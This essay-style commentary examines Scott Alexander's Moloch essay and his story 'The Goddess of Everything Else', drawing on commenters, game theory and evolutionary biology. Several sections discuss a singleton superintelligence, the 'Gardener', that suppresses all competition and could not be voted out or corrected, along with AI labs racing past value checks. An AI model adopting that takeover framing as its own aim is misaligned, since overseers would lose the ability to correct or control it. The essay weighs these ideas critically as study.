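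Another neoreactionary, Hurlock, accused people who hope to master Gnon of wanting to rule the universe. Alexander cheerfully admits to this, though he says he doesn't want to rule it himself. He thinks it is more arrogant to expect the universe to bargain with you. In the meantime he is willing to placate Gnon as much as needed to avoid starvation and invasion, so he disagrees with Land mostly about the long run.

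### 4. The walled garden

In his neoreactionary essay "Capturing Gnon", Warg Franklin proposes controlling these forces inside a single territory. He lists them as capitalism, war, evolution and memetics, the spread of ideas that are good at spreading. His remedies include a strict hierarchy, a "rational theocracy", patriarchy and eugenics. Alexander says he may agree with Franklin more than he has ever agreed with anyone, but tells him he will die anyway. If Franklin's society bans dangerous research, its neighbours can still do it. His society can then lose to them, copy them, or spend more and more of its wealth on walling itself off.

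Real borders protect countries from competition better than this argument suggests. Countries with high taxes survive next to countries with low ones, and a ruler who cares more about her garden than about money can accept being somewhat poorer. A wall can let some competitors through and still work, as long as attackers would lose more than they gain.

Whether it can do that depends on weapons nobody has built yet. In the same comment, Byrnes mentions the view that secure boundaries may be possible only while technology is immature. For example, tiny self-copying machines that spread across borders might be much easier to make than machines that stay within them or a defence that stops them. If so, a single reckless neighbour could ruin every garden. If defence is easier, many gardens could last side by side. Alexander's fourth premise is therefore a guess about future weapons, though he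 writes as if competition alone settled the matter.

### 5. One power over everything

Alexander supplies the best argument against a single ruler. Earlier in the essay, he describes politics as a trade-off between tyranny and discoordination. One person in charge can solve every coordination problem, "but then you risk Stalin". With no central authority, people fall into every trap. He concludes that this is a really hard problem and that we have to accept an unpleasant trade-off. By part VII he has chosen a single ruler for the universe, because he hopes this one will share our values.

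He had also praised monarchs, writing that a king has "permanently won all competitions" and so needn't sacrifice anything to win another. His readers objected that kings depend on generals and officials, and lose their thrones if they fail to keep them happy. Even Stalin had to keep the support of the army and the party elite.

The readers are right about kings, but a superintelligence with machines to do its work might need no generals. That would free it from the competition that corrupts monarchs, but also from everyone who might restrain it. Subjects can sometimes remove a bad king because he needs their help. If the Gardener's designers had misunderstood human values, nobody could vote it out or flee to a neighbouring country. The designers could give some group of people the power to correct it, but then everyone would have a reason to compete for control of that group.

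Even a well-meaning Gardener might not escape competition. An anonymous reviewer in the *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* (2025) notes that the universe is large, and that a Gardener would have to keep devoting resources to expansion and defence in case it met something hostile. If it doubted it would survive, it might start trading away human values like everyone else.

It is also unclear whose values a Gardener would serve. *Rat King 1518* quotes the jurist Carl Schmitt's warning that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat", because people who claim to speak for humanity can treat their enemies as inhuman. Schmitt joined the Nazi party, so he is a strange authority on this, but the danger is real. The essay asks what happens when human values contradict each other, and who would be excluded from the garden. Alexander's list of art, science, philosophy and love avoids the problem by leaving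 out the things people fight about. He and his Christian friend in Ireland could eat dinner together while disagreeing about abortion, but a Gardener would have to decide whether to allow abortion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This raises the question of which people. In another exchange under Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai argued that humans should be slow to share the universe with AIs that have different values, because they can always give power away later, once they have worked out what is right. Carlsmith answered that a few programmers could use the same argument against the rest of humanity, taking all the power first and sharing it later if they decided, with improved judgement, that they should. Dai replied that nobody else would have reason to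 trust them, since plenty of apparent idealists have refused to give up power once they had it. He thought it more prudent never to hold so much power. That is good advice for programmers, and it counts against the plan for a Gardener unless they can build one without ever controlling it.

A garden can also be orderly and bad for what grows there. Leafcutter ants gather leaves for a fungus, protect it with antibiotics, carry it to new nests, and eat it. *Rat King 1518* cites the biologist Thomas Friedrich, who thinks the ants take all the benefit. The fungus hardly ever reproduces sexually and can't leave. The two species coordinate very well, which is a reason to doubt that ending competition is enough to make a garden good for everything in it.

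Carl, in the dialogue about Mot, thinks Alexander was wrong to put every form of cooperation on one scale, with Moloch at one end and a single man in charge at the other. Constitutions and treaties don't fit on that scale, because they let people cooperate while dividing power between them. Shulman's jointly built AI doesn't fit either, since it could enforce a single agreement, such as a ban on some weapon, and leave its makers free to disagree about everything else. Alexander would say that no such arrangement could restrain a superintelligence, which would by definition have more than half the power in the world. That is true if there is only one superintelligence, so his case for a single ruler depends on the forecast in his last premise.

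### 6. The runaway leader

Alexander takes the forecast from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Once people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it can design a better one, which can do the same in turn. If several competing machines improved themselves at once, Alexander says, "we would be super-doomed", but he expects the process to happen so quickly that the leading machine ends up "light-years ahead" and can suppress all competition permanently. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any challenge to itself.

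Late 2026 looks more like the case he feared. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, yet none has visibly pulled far ahead of the others. But their unreleased models are stronger than their public ones, so outsiders can't be sure how close the race is.

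A small lead could also become a large one. Suppose AI that can replace the best human researchers would make research ten times faster, and one laboratory gets it three months before the next. By the time the second laboratory gets it, the first will have made thirty months' progress at the old pace. That might be enough to win, or its rivals might close the gap by stealing or copying its work.

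A race to build the Gardener is itself a multipolar trap. A laboratory that stops to check whether its system shares human values loses time to one that doesn't. Suppose there are two laboratories, and a careful one has a 90 percent chance of getting the values right, while a hasty one has a 50 percent chance. If both are careful or both are hasty, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one is hasty, it finishes first. Suppose also that each laboratory values a good Gardener at 1 if it builds it and at *v* if its rival does, and values a bad one at 0.

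If the rival is careful, care is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 and rushing is worth 0.5, so care is better when *v* is more than one ninth. If the rival is rushing, care is worth 0.5*v* and rushing is worth 0.5 × (1 + *v*)/2, so rushing is better whenever *v* is less than 1. Two laboratories that think fairly well of each other can therefore both be careful, but each will rush if it believes the other is rushing. Alexander's argument can make this worse, because someone convinced that the first Gardener will rule forever, and that a rival's would have the wrong values, has a low *v* and so a strong reason to rush.

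The laboratories would therefore need a way to verify each other's caution, and Alexander expected that kind of coordination to be too weak. If they managed it, they would show that powerful competitors can restrain themselves without a Gardener. Alexander could still answer that their restraint would only have to last until the Gardener was finished, whereas restraint meant to replace the Gardener would have to last forever.

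## The Goddess of Everything Else

A year after the Moloch essay, Alexander imagined a different way to beat competition. In *The Goddess of Everything Else*, a short story he posted on his blog in August 2015, one goddess commands living things to compete. Her sister shows them that they will compete better if they cooperate, without ever forbidding them to compete. After a few billion years, they no longer want to compete at all.

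### The story

Alexander begins by claiming that evil is fertile and that good "just mutates and twists" what evil has made. He thinks Tolkien has this backwards, since Tolkien's villain Morgoth can't create anything and has to make his orcs by corrupting elves.

The Goddess of Cancer has a crab's claws and gives only one order: kill, consume, multiply, conquer. When she gives it over the mudflats, they fill with single-celled creatures fighting each other. The Goddess of Everything Else, who wears peacock feathers, trudges through the bog and sings to them about oak trees, tigers and dolphins. They long for these things but answer that, as Cancer's children, they can only do what she made them for. The Goddess of Everything Else lets them keep multiplying and tells them that "even multiplication itself when pursued with devotion will lead to my service". The cells join together, one becoming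 an eye and another a neuron. The animals they form fly to new islands and multiply far beyond the cells that stayed in the swamp.

Cancer responds by stretching out her left claw and repeating her order to the cells inside the animals. Many obey, and falcons fall out of the sky with tumours, but enough cells resist. Then she stretches out her right claw and gives the order to the animals themselves, which drive whole species to extinction.

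The Goddess of Cancer makes the same two moves at every later stage, turning members against their group and then groups against each other. When her sister sings about beehives, families and friendship, the animals form packs and hives, and humans settle in villages. Cancer then gets some of them to steal from the common store, and gets lions to eat without joining the hunt. Next she sets tribes against each other, and the winners enslave the losers' women and children.

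The third song is about science, music, and white cities where nobody goes hungry. The humans reply that if anyone turns swords into ploughshares, the neighbours will kill them, which is a multipolar trap. The Goddess promises that chieftains who pursue her vision will have greater empires and richer coffers. The tribes begin to trade, and later build cathedrals, steamships, democracies and stock markets. Cancer responds with pogroms and civil wars, and then with nuclear missiles, but the survivors, "even the artists", go back to work.

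Finally the Goddess sits on a park bench and sings to children about a galaxy full of conscious beings who have rewritten their genes and escaped death. Her listeners say, as always, that they belong to Cancer. She laughs and explains that over the generations she has gradually removed the nature Cancer gave them, and now none of it is left. They are free to "do everything else", so they leave Earth and live contentedly among the stars.

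### Cells, hives and tribes

Biologists describe the early stages similarly. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that life became more complex through a few major evolutionary transitions, in which things that had reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into genomes, simple cells merged into complex ones, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Slate Star Codex, pointed out that Alexander's story starts one merger too late. The creatures in his swamp are amoebas, which contain mitochondria descended from free-living bacteria.

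West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set a strict test for a major transition. The group's members must be unable to reproduce without it, and they must have so little conflict that the group behaves like a single organism. Animal bodies and honeybee hives meet both conditions, while humans and vertebrates that breed cooperatively meet neither. By this test, the story's first stage is a major transition, its second is one only for some of the insects, and its third is not one.

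The difference comes from how closely the members are related. Suppose an animal can either raise *C* young of its own or help its mother raise *B* more. The group gains from its help whenever *B* is greater than *C*. But natural selection favours helping only when

*r*ₕ*B* > *r*ₒ*C*,

where *r*ₕ is the helper's relatedness to the young it would help to raise and *r*ₒ its relatedness to its own. Say it could raise two young of its own or three of its mother's. If the mother keeps one mate for life, her young are the helper's full siblings, related to it by a half, just as its own young would be. Helping is worth 1.5 and breeding 1, so it helps. If the mother has taken a new mate, her young are half-siblings, related by a quarter. Helping is now worth only 0.75, so the animal breeds for itself and the group ends up with one fewer.

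According to West and colleagues, cells have formed permanent bodies only where daughter cells stay together after dividing, so that all the cells are clones. Insects have formed permanent colonies only where the ancestral queens mated for life with one male or reproduced without sex. The separate cells of slime moulds gather into a body when conditions are harsh, but they can still live apart. A larger reward for cooperating doesn't make up for lower relatedness.

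This is a serious difference from the story, in which separate creatures cooperate once they see how much they can gain. The people who trade with each other or build a cathedral are mostly strangers. Returning favours and punishing cheats may help hold these groups together, but bodies hold together for a different reason, so we can learn little from the success of bodies about how long civilizations will last.

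### How a body controls its cells

Even clones can come into conflict, because cells mutate. A cell that divides too often will leave more descendants than its neighbours for as long as the body lives. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, the cancer researcher Athena Aktipis lists five things that healthy cells do for the body and that cancer cells cheat on: limiting their own division, dying when they should, doing their particular job, sharing resources, and looking after their surroundings.

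Bodies have several defences against cheats. Most cells divide only when they receive the right signals, many damaged cells destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of the rest. *Cancer across the tree of life*, a review by Aktipis and colleagues, counts at least seven separate origins of complex multicellular life, including animals, land plants and two groups of fungi. Each lineage had to evolve its own ways of suppressing cheats.

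These defences evolved because bodies compete. An animal that dies young of a tumour leaves fewer offspring than one that keeps its cells under control, so weak defences tend to disappear. Sam Rosen made this point in the comments on Slate Star Codex and concluded that nobody in the story tricks Cancer. The creatures ask her whether they may kill, consume, multiply and conquer "at a higher level", and she says yes. The competition she drives between bodies suppresses the competition she drives between the cells inside them. Honeybee workers similarly destroy eggs that other workers lay, which keeps the hive orderly as it competes with other hives.

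Cooperation can also help the tumour. Aktipis suggests that cells in advanced cancers may evolve to cooperate, for instance by releasing growth factors that the whole colony can use. This cooperation would fit the Goddess's advice but harm the patient.

### Release from the drive to multiply

In the first three stages, creatures cooperate because it helps them multiply and conquer. If the pattern continued, humanity would become a single organism, ready to compete with any others it met. A commenter called Mengsk thought the story was really heading there, with people collaborating so well that they become something like the Borg, the hive-minded cyborgs of *Star Trek*. But the Goddess promises billions of beings, "every one different", who have lost the drive to compete. The earlier stages contain nothing like this and give no reason to expect it.

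The only reason she offers is that she has been wearing the drive away, which is partly right. Natural selection gave animals desires that usually led them to have as many descendants as possible, such as a desire for sex and a fondness for their young, but it never gave them a wish for that result. People with contraception can satisfy these desires and have few children or none. Another commenter, Paul Torek, wrote a dialogue in which the humans tell Cancer that they never heard her order properly. Cancer hadn't noticed, because their behaviour had always seemed to fit it "in the local context". Competition can therefore produce creatures that care about other things, and the story's best example is the artists who go back to work after a nuclear war.

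But everyone would have to lose the drive permanently. Nate Gabriel wrote an extra scene in which Cancer visits the galactic utopia and repeats her order. Most people ignore her, but a few minds give up their other values for an advantage and start copying themselves. Suppose one settler in a million kept the old drive, and this settler's line doubled every generation while everyone else only replaced themselves. After twenty generations the line would outnumber everyone else, unless they stopped it.

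People would also have something to fight over. When the Goddess releases them from the old command, she says they are no longer driven to multiply, conquer and kill, but leaves out "consume", perhaps for the metre. But James D. Miller asked whether the happy ending requires the second law of thermodynamics to be false, because otherwise selection would favour whoever was best at taking resources from others.

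In the last song, the billions of beings are "ruled over by omnibenevolent angels", which could solve these problems. Alexander doesn't say who made the angels or how they rule, and he never mentions them again, but benevolent rulers of a whole galaxy are hard to tell apart from a Gardener. A commenter, Jeremy, asked whether this stage was a reference to superintelligence, since competition would otherwise survive among the stars. If so, the Goddess needs the same help as Elua to make her victory last.

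### The Goddess and Elua

Alexander doesn't mention Elua in the story or in his two replies to comments, which are about the difficulty of writing longer fiction and about alliteration. His readers made the connection. One of them, TeMPOraL, wrote that Moloch is the Goddess of Cancer and Elua the Goddess of Everything Else. The Do-Operator agreed about Moloch but had doubts about Elua. Royal Night Guard gave a good reason for doubt, which is that Elua is the god of humans, and some things other than cancer don't matter to humans.

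Alphaceph complained that a machine filling the universe with paperclips would serve the Goddess of Everything Else as well as a humane machine would, since both are highly organised. She seems kinder than that because Alexander has her sing only about things his readers already like. A universe of paperclips would be a defeat for Elua, however well its parts cooperated.

The Goddess wins by redirecting competition, so that even conquest ends up serving her, whereas the Elua of "Meditations on Moloch" needs a power that ends competition. LTP noticed that her victory looks inevitable, which would let someone who believed the story simply wait for it, while the essay calls for a great deal of effort.

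JenniferRM saw that if the universe tends towards utopia anyway, people building AI might have less need to write human values into a superintelligence. She wasn't sure that it does, and the first three stages are poor grounds for relying on it. In each, cooperation succeeded because it helped one group outdo another. AIs that cooperated with each other could outdo us in the same way.

Her method is also slow and cruel. She speaks of "long generations of suffering", and the extinct species and enslaved women of the earlier stages never reach the stars. A Gardener might spare later generations such suffering, but it could also rule them badly forever.

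### A parable or a forecast

History may also seem to have a direction in the story only because the story follows the lineages that turned out well. Most living things are still single cells, and some organisms have reversed a transition. West and colleagues mention parasites that have lost their mitochondria. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *The Goddess of Everything Else* objected in a comment that the Goddess loses interest in every species but ours once the tribes go to war. She never sings about different species living together in balance, and a single species comes to dominate the rest. The reader found it "suspicious how Everything Else happened to get crushed along the way".

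The obvious reply, that this is a parable, is a fair defence of the ending but works less well for the sequence as a whole. Alexander introduces the goddesses as "poetic personification", and he tagged the story as fiction. TeMPOraL, answering LTP, called it "a dream, a possible future" that people would have to bring about themselves. That reading makes the Goddess more like Elua, because her victory then needs our help as well. The ending persuades largely because the three stages before it look like things that really happened, and a reader who takes them as evidence is treating the parable as a forecast.

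Other people have since adapted the story for performance. In the Rational Animations film (2023), Liv Boeree voices both goddesses, and the description refers viewers to the Moloch essay and *Studies On Slack*. *The Goddess of Everything Else (Abridged)* is written for two people to read aloud at Secular Solstice, a nonreligious winter gathering with songs and speeches. It omits the tumours and the sentence in which the new animals multiply far beyond the cells that stayed in the swamp. The audience still hears the Goddess promise that cooperation will serve Cancer's command, but doesn't hear that the promise came true.
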